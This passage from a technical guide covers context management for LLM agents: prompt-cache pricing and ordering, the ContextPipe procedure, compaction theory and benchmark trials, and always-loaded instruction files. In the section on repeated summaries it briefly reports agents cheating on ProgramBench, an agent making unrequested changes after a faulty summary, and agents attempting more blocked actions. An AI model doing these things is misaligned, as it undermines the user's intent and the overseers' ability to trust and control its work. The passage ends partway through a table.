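The measurement also depends on whether the entry is added or replaces another. Adding it as a sixth entry measures what it contributes beyond the other five, while replacing the fifth entry with it keeps the number of entries constant and measures only whether it is better than the one it replaced.

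Few entries are eligible 1,000 times. An entry that ranks sixth for 20 queries a month, and is loaded 10% of the time, would appear about twice a month, which is too rarely to judge it individually. The developer can combine the results for all sixth-ranked entries to learn whether loading six entries is better than loading five, though not whether any particular entry helps.

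## Ordering the context and keeping the prompt cache usable

The order in which a program places its chosen items affects how well the model uses them. It also affects the price, because providers charge much less for the opening of a context if they processed the same opening in a recent call.

### How a prompt cache works

As a model processes its input, it computes numbers for each token, called key-value states, that it uses when processing later tokens. A token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two calls begin with the same 30,000 tokens, the provider can store the states for those tokens from the first call and reuse them in the second. If one token changes, the stored states from that point on can't be reused.

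A prompt cache therefore reuses the longest unchanged opening, or prefix, and according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the match has to be exact. Anthropic's API arranges each request as tool definitions, then system instructions, then messages, so editing one tool's description makes the whole cached context unusable. If the router company's assistant sorts three manual passages by similarity, a slightly different question can swap the first two, and then nothing from the first passage onwards matches, even though the text is the same.

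Stored prefixes also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that wrote or reused them. If the model takes four minutes to answer, the next call has to start within about a minute. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes on its newer models. Both companies offer a longer lifetime at a higher price.

A marker called a breakpoint sets where the stored prefix ends. A common mistake is to place it after text that changes on every call, such as a timestamp, so the developer pays to store a new prefix each time and never reuses one.

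### What cached text costs

These are standard prices per million tokens in early December 2026, from Anthropic and Google Cloud. The price for storing text replaces the normal input price.

| Model | Input | Storing text in the cache | Reading cached text | Cached rate as a share of input price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$8.00 | \$10.00 | \$0.20 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$4.00 | \$5.00 | \$0.20 | 5% |
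| Claude Haiku 5.5 (up to 100,000 tokens) | \$0.10 | \$0.125 | \$0.01 | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | \$4.00 | None listed | \$0.20 | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | \$3.00 | \$3.75 from 12 January 2027 | \$0.15 | 5% |

On GPT-6.2 Astra, cached text costs 5% of the input price, and storing it costs 125% for 30 minutes or 250% for 12 hours. Some Google models also have a storage fee. Gemini 3.8 Flash's is \$0.50 per million tokens per hour, and reusing the cached text once an hour saves more than that.

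Storing text for the shorter period pays off after one reuse. At a cached rate of 10%, processing a prefix twice costs 1.35 times its normal price with the cache and 2 times without it. Over ten calls, it costs 2.15 times the normal price with the cache and 10 times without it. Text that only one call will use should come after the last breakpoint, so that the developer doesn't pay to store it.

Caching can make a longer context cheaper than a shorter one. OpenAI's newer models only cache prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens. By OpenAI's calculation, a developer with 221 or more tokens of fixed instructions would pay less over ten calls by adding enough useful material to reach that minimum.

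### When removing old text saves money

With a prompt cache, removing stale text from a context can raise the cost of the next call, because the model has to process everything after the removed text again. Without a cache, removing stale text always lowers that cost.

Suppose a context has 50,000 tokens, all cached, and the first 10,000 are stale. Cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, so if the program changes nothing, the next call costs the equivalent of 5,000 full-price tokens. If it removes the stale text, the remaining 40,000 tokens no longer match the cache and cost the full price, so the call costs 35,000 more. Each later call costs 1,000 less because it omits 10,000 cached tokens, so the removal pays for itself after 35 later calls.

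More generally, let $s$ be the number of tokens removed and $a$ the number that come after them. Let $r$ be the cached price as a share of the full price, and $w$ the price of processing text again, which is 1, or 1.25 where the provider charges for storing it. The number of later calls needed to recover the cost is

$$k = \frac{wa - r(a + s)}{rs}$$

In the example, lower cached prices lengthen the wait:

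| Cached rate | Calls to recover the cost, no charge for storing | With the 25% charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 45 |
| 5% | 75 | 95 |
| 2.5% | 155 | 195 |

The position of the stale text matters as much as its length. If only 5,000 tokens came after it, removing it would pay for itself after four calls at the 10% rate. If the cache has expired, for example after a long break by the customer, the model must reprocess the whole context anyway, so removing stale text saves money immediately.

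The calculation covers only input cost. On Claude Fable 5.2, the removal in the example would have a one-time cost of about 39 cents. If a completed task is worth \$10, that is worth paying when the stale text lowers the chance of success by more than about 4 percentage points.

### Measured savings

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how caching affects research agents that search the web. They tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running 40 sessions for each model and condition, with 10,000 tokens of instructions per session. To control how much text the provider could reuse, they inserted a random identifier at a chosen point so that everything after it could not be cached.

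Compared with no caching, the best setting for each model cut costs by 41% to 80% and the delay before the answer began by 6% to 31%. Caching only the instructions saved about as much as caching everything. For GPT-4o, an older model, caching only the instructions cut the delay by 31%, while caching everything increased it by 9%. The researchers say the likely cause is the extra work of storing tool results.

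Their advice to cache only stable text fits short sessions with long instructions. In a long session, most of the input is history. History makes up 79% of the input in the earlier example of an agent that makes 50 calls, and caching only the agent's starting context would leave all of that at full price. OpenAI therefore recommends adding new messages at the end and leaving earlier ones unchanged.

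Lumer et al. and OpenAI both advise moving timestamps and user details out of the start of the instructions. Other causes of cache misses are harder to spot. Some programming languages, such as Swift and Go, can write the fields of a tool call in a random order, which changes the text but not its meaning.

Tools are a particular problem because tool definitions come first in the prompt, and an agent may need different tools at different steps. To work around this, Anthropic lets a program define a new tool in a message partway through the conversation. OpenAI lets a program keep a fixed list of definitions and restrict which tools the model can call.

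### ContextPipe

*ContextPipe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines ordering, shortening and caching in one procedure. It compares assembling a context to running a database query, since both must work within a fixed amount of space and use a cache well.

The context consists of sections, such as the agent's identity, its rules, tool definitions, memory and history. Each section has an estimated length $t_i$, a priority for compression, and a label for how widely it stays the same: across all sessions (global), within one session (session), or not at all (none). Before each call, the program decides three things:

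- the order of the sections, $\pi$;
- which sections survive, $\mu$, where $\mu_i$ is 1 if section $i$ stays and 0 if it does not;
- where to put the cache markers, $M$, up to the provider's maximum number.

It must satisfy four constraints:

- **Budget:** the surviving sections fit, so $\sum_{i:\,\mu_i = 1} t_i \le B$, where $B$ is the window minus a reserve.
- **Precedence:** the identity and rules keep their fixed places.
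- **Protection:** sections with the priority "never" always survive.
- **Pairing:** each tool result stays next to the tool call that produced it.

How much the program shortens depends on the pressure, which is the share of the window that the call is likely to fill:

$$P = \frac{T + R}{L}$$

where $T$ is the current input, $R$ is a reserve for the model's answer and $L$ is the limit. The reserve is the 75th percentile of recent answer lengths, because an average would be too small for the occasional very long answer. The program also calculates the pressure without the reserve and applies the stricter of the two results. There are four tiers:

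| Pressure | Tier | What the program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | Normal | Nothing |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | TrimSchemas | Remove definitions of tools that the call is unlikely to use |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | CompactHistory | Replace the oldest tool results with placeholders |
| 0.90 and above | AggressivePrune | Also drop the oldest rounds of the conversation |

With a limit of 200,000 tokens, a current input of 140,000 and a reserve of 12,000, the pressure is 0.76 and the program starts clearing old tool results. It can also save any section of 10,000 tokens or more to disk and leave a reference in its place.

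The program sorts the sections from most to least stable (global, then session, then none), so a section that changes on every call cannot come before one that stays the same. It puts the cache markers at the boundaries between these three groups.

The sort ignores length, which also matters. Suppose each section changes independently, with probability $q_i$ per call. Comparing the two possible orders of any neighbouring pair shows that the program reprocesses the fewest tokens on average if it sorts by

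$$\frac{q_i}{(1 - q_i)\,t_i}$$

from lowest to highest. Take a 300-token note that changes in 5% of calls and a 20,000-token document that changes in 10%. With the note first, the model reprocesses about 2,900 tokens per call on average. With the document first, it reprocesses about 2,000. Sorting by stability alone would put the note first.

### Fixed rules instead of a search

ContextPipe does not search for the best context. Xu and colleagues explain that the general problem is NP-hard and that caching complicates it further, but with at most 30 sections, a search for the best set would often be feasible. A more important obstacle, which they also acknowledge, is that no one can precisely measure the value of the information in each token, so a search would have no reliable quantity to maximise.

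Fixed rules also produce exactly the same request from the same inputs, which helps the cache and lets a developer replay a failed call. The program records every step it took or skipped, with the reason. But it deletes text by age and type, so an old tool result that the agent still needs is among the first removed.

### A preliminary test

Xu and colleagues compared ContextPipe with an append-only baseline, which keeps everything and adds new text at the end. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on software problems from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. They report 31% fewer tokens, 23% fewer model calls and 9% less response time. The averages per run are slightly less favourable:

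| Average per run | Append-only | ContextPipe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,045,222 | 730,978 | −30.1% |
| Input tokens not in the cache | 46,581 | 99,967 | +114.6% |
| Share of input read from the cache | 95.3% | 86.2% | −9.1 points |
| Model calls | 30.2 | 25.0 | −17.2% |
| Response time | 204 s | 188 s | −7.8% |

The test covered only 3 of the 79 problems in the chosen subset, with three runs of each. Xu and colleagues describe a tie in quality, but nine runs per method are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. About half of the token savings came from making fewer calls, which could partly be chance.

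Each time ContextPipe moved to a stricter tier, it changed the opening of the context. In one run, the share of input read from the cache fell from 99% to 8% when ContextPipe removed tool definitions, then returned to 100% on the next call. The removal happened at a pressure of 0.20, far below the stated threshold of 0.60, which suggests the test used different thresholds or another rule raised the tier.

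Whether ContextPipe saves money depends on the price of cached text. With $r$ as the cached price, the input for a run costs the equivalent of

$$E(r) = \text{uncached tokens} + r \times \text{cached tokens}$$

The two methods have the same input cost at $r = 0.145$. When cached input is priced at 10% of the uncached price, ContextPipe's input costs about 11% more than the baseline's, and at Fable 5.2's 2.5% it costs 62% more. These figures exclude output, which costs five times as much as input on Fable 5.2 and which ContextPipe cut by 23.5%. At Fable 5.2's prices, the saving on output would cover the difference if the baseline wrote more than about 1,250 tokens per call, which is plausible for a coding agent.

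### Declaring the budget in a query

Developers can also state a token budget and leave the arithmetic to a program. Gong (2026), in *Structured Prompt Language*, presents a language modelled on SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A developer writes a query that sets the total number of tokens, lists the sources to include with a limit for each, and specifies their order.

The query in Gong's example allows 3,000 tokens for retrieved documents, 500 for the conversation history, 200 for the question and 2,000 for the answer, out of a total of 8,000. An EXPLAIN command prints this allocation with an estimated cost of \$0.0412 before any model runs, so a developer can catch an oversized source.

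The language controls how much text goes in, and the developer chooses the information. If the sources exceed the budget, the program compresses the largest first, by up to half, however useful they are. Suppose the documents take 4,000 tokens and the history 1,500, and the total is 520 over the budget. The program cuts the documents to 3,480 and keeps the whole history, even if the documents contain the answer and the history is small talk. Gong chose this rule so that no source would lose all its space.

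The example query also sorts documents by relevance. This may help the model, but it can change the order between questions and so prevent the provider from reusing the cached text.

### The order that suits the model

Prompt caching works best when stable text comes first and changing text comes last. This order usually works well for the model too when it comes to the newest part of the context, since the user's request and the latest tool results belong at the end. The two aims conflict when older text becomes important again.

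Recent evidence suggests that order makes little difference to quality in short contexts. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) asked 11 configurations of language models to rate workplace messages for relevance, ten at a time. Placing the relevant messages last instead of first raised the accuracy score by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Changing the mix of relevant and irrelevant messages had more than three times the effect.

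These contexts had only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. An exploratory test with 30 messages suggested that models begin to overlook text in the middle as the context grows, which is consistent with the position effects described earlier. A developer can therefore use the order that suits the cache in short contexts with little risk, but testing both orders is safer for long ones.

Repeating text is often a cheap alternative to moving it. Suppose a customer's question depends on a 2,000-token manual page that sits 30,000 tokens into a context of 150,000. Moving the page to the end would force the model to process the 118,000 tokens after it again. On Fable 5.2, adding a second copy at the end costs 2 cents, and moving the page would cost about \$1.16 more than that.

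Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's models place a request's top-level instructions after the rest of the input, where a program can change them without affecting the cache. OpenAI bills these tokens at full price on every call. Over 50 calls, 1,000 tokens of instructions in this position would cost as much as 50,000 full-price tokens, compared with about 3,700 if they were in a cached message at the start. OpenAI recommends the end position only for guidance that applies to a single request.

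Adding text at the end works less well when a fact has changed. If the customer replaces their R200 with an R300, a new message can state the change without affecting the cache, but the old statement stays in the context and may mislead the model, as the rival codes did in Liu's experiment. The developer has to weigh that risk against rewriting the history, which invalidates the cache from the first edit onward. If the program has to rewrite the history anyway because the window is nearly full, it can remove outdated statements with almost no extra processing.

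## Shortening a history that no longer fits

Adding new text only at the end keeps the prompt cache usable, but eventually the history fills the window or grows long enough to harm the model's answers. The program then has to compact it.

### When and how agents compact

Most agents compact at a fixed threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). ContextPipe, described above, starts removing text at 60%. Other agents compact at regular intervals. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a late threshold leaves stale and mistaken text in the context for many steps, while a regular interval can interrupt a half-finished subtask and erase information it needs. A better moment is hard to predict. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) looked for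 warning signs in the agent's actions before each compaction and found only a modest effect.

The program has four options:

- It can clear old tool results, leaving the tool call and a short placeholder.
- It can drop whole rounds, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, starting with the oldest.
- It can save text to a file and leave a pointer to it in the context.
- It can have a model write a summary.

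Old tool results are the obvious thing to shorten first in a coding agent's history. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that they made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

A summary usually follows a template. The one in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has headings for decisions, open tasks, constraints, pending requests and identifiers, and it requires the model to copy the identifiers exactly. Many agents combine the options. Claude Code, for example, tries steps that take less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, before it asks for a summary.

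A saved transcript is useful only if the agent knows it exists. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent has little reason to look for something it does not know the program removed. Claude Code therefore adds a notice that the summary may be out of date and includes the location of the full transcript.

### The price of a summary

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of summarising an 800,000-token coding session in 100,000 tokens. At Claude Fable 5's prices, reading the history costs \$8 and writing the summary costs \$5, for a total of \$13. The model writes about 65 tokens per second, so the summary takes about 26 minutes.

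At Fable 5.2's lower prices the total would be \$10.40, or about \$4.16 if the whole history were in the prompt cache. Caching does not shorten the writing time, but a shorter summary does, since 5,000 tokens take 77 seconds at the same speed.

Because of these costs, agents summarise the history once and continue from that summary instead of writing a fresh one from the full record before every call, even if that record is still on disk.

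### Two games

Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a game against an opponent who stands for whatever the agent will need later. In the selection game, the history consists of items $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with sizes $s(x_i)$. The game has three stages:

1. The opponent fixes the items.
2. The program keeps a subset $S$ whose total size is at most the budget $B$.
3. A query $q$ arrives, and the program receives a score $v_q(S)$ between 0 and 1 for how well the kept items answer it.

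Shortening a history resembles the knapsack problem, except that an item's value depends on a question nobody has asked yet. Clearing tool results and dropping rounds are both ways to choose what to leave out.

In the generation game, the program can write any text that fits in the budget, including text that appears nowhere in the history. A condenser turns the history into a message, and an interpreter answers the query from that message. When a model writes the summary, the condenser is the summarising call and the interpreter is the later call that reads the summary.

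The error is $1 - v_q$. The theory covers the average error when the history and query come from a known distribution, and the worst-case error when an opponent picks the most damaging query without seeing the compacted text.

### Compaction as a one-way message

Computer scientists were studying a similar problem long before language models. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it that Alice does not know. She can send him only one message. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length in bits of the shortest message that lets Bob answer within a given error.

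Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest budget for the generation game equals this number. The proof is short because Alice's strategy is a condenser and Bob's is an interpreter, so any solution to one problem also solves the other. Known results about messages therefore apply to compaction.

Suppose an agent lists the 200 outside packages that a program uses, out of a million possible ones. After compaction, the user asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. That list could name any package, so the compacted context must identify all 200 exactly. This takes at least $200 \times \log_2(1{,}000{,}000/200)$, or about 2,460 bits, however capable the model is. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of packages.

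Lower limits like this one apply to every model. Upper limits are less useful in practice because they show only that some method works within the budget, not that a language model can carry it out.

### Where selection needs a larger budget

Any selection is also an allowed summary, so the best possible summary is at least as good as the best possible selection. Tirmazi and colleagues also give a family of queries for which the best summary is strictly better.

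Suppose the history contains some of the items in a catalogue of $n$, where each item's name takes $\log_2 n$ bits, and the query asks for the exact list of items in the history. With generation, the program can write one bit per catalogue entry, 1 if the item is in the history and 0 if it is not, which takes $n$ bits. Selection needs a budget of $n \log_2 n$ bits. For a catalogue of 1,024 items, generation needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240, ten times as many.

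Selection has to keep so much because the program can only keep or drop items. To avoid any error, it has to keep a different subset for each of the $2^n$ possible histories. There are only $2^n$ subsets, so it has to use all of them, including the full catalogue. It can keep the full catalogue only from the history that contains every item, so it can't drop anything from that history.

The result requires perfect answers and a catalogue available to both the condenser and the interpreter. It shows that a gap can exist, but ordinary agent histories may not have one.

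The model also covers only one compaction, done before the query is known, and assumes that the agent answers from the compacted text alone. Repeated compaction can only lose more information, but many agents can recover information by reading a file again or rerunning a command.

### A Bloom filter as the yardstick

Tirmazi and colleagues measured a real system against the theory on set membership, the task of deciding whether a given item was on a list. The smallest possible size for this task is known, and a Bloom filter comes close to it.

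A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the item was never recorded. If all are 1, it probably was, although other items may have set those bits.

For $N$ items and a false-positive rate of $\varepsilon$, a Bloom filter needs about

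$$1.44\, N \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. At a rate of 1%, $\log_2 100$ is 6.64, so each item takes about 9.6 bits. A list of 15,000 items takes about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, and the theoretical minimum is about 12.5 kilobytes.

### A deployed endpoint at close to chance

Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context and told the model to write a summary solely for answering whether a given address was on the list. They then asked this question for 200 addresses, half of them from the list, and repeated the experiment three times with different addresses.

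The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%. Always answering "no" would give an error rate of 50%. When the full list stayed in the context, the error rate was 2%, so compaction caused the failure.

The summaries were only about 14,000 bits long, or 1,800 characters. They described the list in general terms, mentioning for example its many fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal. A Bloom filter of the same size would have been wrong on about 32% of the questions, and any method that never misses a recorded item would have been wrong on at least about 26%. The model could have done better at that length, but much of the problem was that it wrote so little. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) also found that models write short and inconsistent summaries when they compress 96,000 tokens in one call.

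Questions about exact membership are a much harder test of a summary than most work is. A list of unrelated addresses has almost no gist for a summary to keep, and each address was equally likely to be asked about. In a typical coding session, later steps depend mostly on a few facts, such as the goal, the latest error and the files the agent has changed. The researchers describe the experiment as a snapshot of one service, one model and one kind of question.

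Some ordinary work does resemble the test. After processing 3,000 refund requests, the router company's assistant needs to know whether it has already handled a particular customer's request, and a summary such as "refunded many customers in March" could lead it to pay someone twice. It can avoid this by keeping the list in a file or database and looking customers up. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument with an agent that tosses coins. Summaries of a fixed length will eventually lose some of the outcomes, but an agent that can search a saved record does not need to keep the outcomes in its context.

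### Trials of removal against summary

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared clearing with summarising on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. One version of the agent cleared tool results more than ten turns old. Another version condensed 21 turns at a time into a running summary and kept the last ten turns intact. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Full history | Old results cleared | Summary |
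|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, \$1.12 | 15.0%, \$0.55 | 16.0%, \$0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, \$0.51 | 24.6%, \$0.46 | 24.8%, \$0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, \$1.29 | 54.8%, \$0.61 | 53.8%, \$0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, \$0.41 | 35.6%, \$0.18 | 36.0%, \$0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, \$0.56 | 36.4%, \$0.24 | 31.4%, \$0.25 |

Both methods roughly halved the cost in most cases, and the only significant changes in solve rate were the two drops in the last row. Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with clearing, possibly because summaries hide the signs of failure that would make an agent stop. In a test on 50 problems, clearing results throughout and summarising only after 43 turns cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

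The right settings depend on the agent program. In OpenHands, another coding agent, keeping only the last ten tool results hurt performance badly, and it took 58 to match the performance of summarisation.

Later trials used other tasks and smaller token budgets. In the next table, the AppWorld and OfficeBench rows compare dropping the oldest rounds against writing a general-purpose summary, with a budget of around 4,000 tokens. The last two rows use a budget of 16,000 tokens and the removal rules from *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

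| Study | Test and model | Full history | Old text removed | Plain summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | AppWorld, GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 45.8% | 43.5% |
| Kang and colleagues | OfficeBench, GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* | AppWorld, Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 58.3% | 46.1% |
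| Nguyen and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 | 59.2% | 61.4% | 55.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.7 | – | 71.3% | 70.3% |

Neither summarisation nor selection is consistently better. On AppWorld, the better method differed between MiniMax-M3 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. In theory, the best summary is never worse than the best selection, but the summaries models write are often far from the best possible.

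The instructions for writing the summary can matter more than the choice of method. Kang and colleagues collected tasks on which the agent succeeded with its full history but failed with a summary, and had a model rewrite the instructions to prevent the losses. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AppWorld from 43.5% to 56.5%. The same instructions did not transfer to newer models. MiniMax-M3 scored about 62% with them and Kimi-K2.7-Code 40% to 43%, both lower than with the plain summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression* tuned a prompt on MiniMax-M3 that scored 77.1% on that model and 84.5% on Kimi-K2.7-Code, slightly higher than Kimi-K2.7-Code scored with its full history.

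Nguyen and colleagues' method shortens the history without calling a model. It keeps the task description and the most recent turns intact. In older turns, it drops tool results longer than 500 characters, cuts the agent's reasoning to 300 characters and reduces each tool call to a short signature that lets the agent repeat the call. On Terminal-Bench it cost \$0.19 per task, compared with \$0.26 for summaries and \$0.40 for the full history. Its six-point lead over summaries amounts to only about five of the 89 tasks. The researchers suggest that a mostly accurate summary discourages an agent from reopening files, so the agent does not discover what the summary left out.

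Dropping a little text at every turn can cost more than dropping nothing, because each change invalidates the prompt cache. In the SWE-bench test with Kimi K2.7, a sliding window that kept the latest turns scored highest, at 72.8%, but cost \$0.26 per problem, compared with \$0.24 for the full history and \$0.19 for Nguyen and colleagues' method. On a much longer task, speeding up programs for graphics chips over 400 steps, the sliding window made the programs 2.86 times as fast and cost \$21.52 per problem. Summaries made them 3.47 times as fast for \$8.10, and the removal rules made them 3.58 times as fast for \$8.32.

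Shortening the history can save money but make the agent slower. Kang and colleagues' method cut the cost of an AppWorld task from \$0.331 to \$0.285, but in a separate test with a small model, it raised the median time from 73 to 88 seconds. The cost figures ignore prompt caching, which could remove the saving.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the compaction method. Salle and colleagues tested five methods with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, compacting at 160,000 tokens, and none beat an ordinary summary that the agent wrote itself. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary made little difference to Opus 4.6 but lowered GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research, from 0.59 to 0.43. The PaperBench scores are rough because they come from only three tasks with two runs each.

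Belcak and colleagues compacted far more often, at thresholds between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Across six agent benchmarks, scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also tried summarising after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 then scored 70.2%, against 70.0% with the full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4%, against 84.4%. They estimate that regular compaction made these tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper. This assumes that providers pass on the savings from serving shorter contexts, but most charge the same price per token at any length.

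Compaction sometimes measurably lowers accuracy. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, compaction halved the number of tokens in runs with more than 60,000 tokens per call but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points (interval 1.6 to 5.0).

A reasonable default for coding agents is to clear old tool results in large batches, which invalidates the prompt cache less often, and to summarise only when clearing no longer frees enough space.

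### When summaries build on summaries

In most agents, each new summary draws on the previous one and replaces it. A fact with a 95% chance of surviving each compaction would have a 60% chance of surviving ten and a 21% chance of surviving thirty. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary also affects the searches and summaries that follow. Systems that can go back to the original text should not have this problem.

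Salle and colleagues measured how many rules summaries omitted on ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild an existing program and forbids three kinds of cheating. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Only runs that compacted often produced late summaries, so part of the rise may reflect which models those runs used. In the runs where cheating occurred, it began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules did not start it.

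Benchmark scores can hide these losses. On the same tests, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well after many compactions as after few, probably because their work was in files they could reread. A rule that exists only in the conversation can't be recovered that way. Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions people had given in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

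Summaries can introduce errors as well as omit facts. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), the summary turned an instruction to patch one place into an order to remove a function's calls everywhere, and the agent made changes the user had not requested. Most deviations in that study appeared within a few steps of compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression* tested 590 compactions by restarting the agent from the same point with the original text and with the summary. With the summary, the agent attempted about 0.11 more blocked actions on average in the first step and repeated more of its earlier lookups in the following steps.

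A program can prevent some of this by never summarising the rules. Lindenbauer et al. and Nguyen et al. both kept the original instructions and task description word for word. Keeping 1,000 tokens of rules in the cache for 500 calls costs about 10 cents on Fable 5.2. Instructions the user adds later need the same protection and are usually short enough to copy in full.

Nguyen and colleagues also never compact text that they have already compacted. Each compaction discards the previous shortened block and builds a new one from the original text written since the last compaction. This prevents the wording from drifting through repeated compaction, but any detail that the agent has not repeated disappears after two compactions. The agent can recover such details from a saved transcript if it has the transcript's location and searches it.

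## Deciding which standing instructions to load in every session

An agent can lose a rule that exists only in the conversation, so developers put lasting instructions in a file that the agent's program loads at the start of every session. This file is commonly called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects that have one.

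Most of the instructions are specific to one project, such as how to run its tests or which files to leave alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of "always use conda", where conda is a tool for installing software packages. An agent that obeys this in a project that uses uv, a rival tool, breaks the set-up.

### Why the files grow

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 projects. The average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its life, and the median file ended with 39. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were removed in rewrites that cut at least 75% of a file. After these rewrites, the files grew faster than before.

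Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added an instruction. Adding one is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing which mistake it prevents. If $h(a)$ is the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction when it is $a$ edits old, the share of instructions that survive is

$$\prod_{a} \big(1 - h(a)\big)$$

In Chakrabarti's fitted model, $h$ halves about every three edits. The product then levels off above zero, and about 75% of instructions stay until someone rewrites the file. Programs that write new instructions from past sessions add to the growth, and the next section covers them.

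Recording the reason for each instruction seems to limit how much the set grows. In a simulation, a language model maintained a set of instructions for 51 rounds without seeing the requirements they had to meet. Without comments, the set grew to about three times the size of the reference instructions. When the model wrote a comment explaining each instruction, the set ended only 1.4% larger than the reference. The program removed the comments before the answering model read the instructions, so they used none of its context. With or without comments, the answers met only 44% of the requirements.

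A size limit on the main file can move the growth into other files. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a personal project whose AGENTS.md grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. An automatic limit then cut it to 1,435 words by the end of the six-week study. Over the same period, the full set of rules, including files that the agent opens only when needed, grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words.

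### Effects on cost and task success

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted every task with no file, with a model-written file, and with the developers' file. The table shows the averages over the four agents.

| Always-loaded file | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | \$0.46 |
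| Written by a model | 57.8% | \$0.56 |
| Written by developers | 62.0% | \$0.55 |

Instruction files written by developers and by a model both raised costs by a statistically significant amount, but neither changed the success rate significantly compared with no file. The developers' files did significantly better than the model's. On 300 tasks from well-known projects, model-written files raised the cost by 20% and lowered the success rate by half a percentage point, a drop well within chance.

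The agents acted on the files. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Overviews of the project's folders did not help them find the right files sooner. The overviews probably repeated what the agents could read elsewhere, since files written by a model raised the success rate by 2.7% on average when the researchers deleted all other documentation.

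Other studies differ on running time and token use but not much on success. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites a study in which AGENTS.md files cut running time by 28% and tokens by 16%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared several ways of supplying the same kind of information to Claude Code and Codex and found no measurable change in correctness, although with 17 tasks it could detect only a very large change.

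### Compliance in small and large files

An instruction helps only if the agent follows it. Compliance is the probability that the agent follows an instruction in a session where that instruction is relevant. Dilution is a fall in compliance as other instructions are added to the file.

IFScale, a benchmark from 2025, measures dilution by asking models to write a text that includes a list of keywords. Liu and colleagues rescored its results for 24 model configurations. The models included between 92% and 100% of the keywords when given 10, but between 7% and 69% when given 500. These are older models, but the share fell for every configuration.

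Experiments with files of realistic size have found no such loss. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function with a particular comment and varied the length of the file containing this instruction.

| Length of the file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
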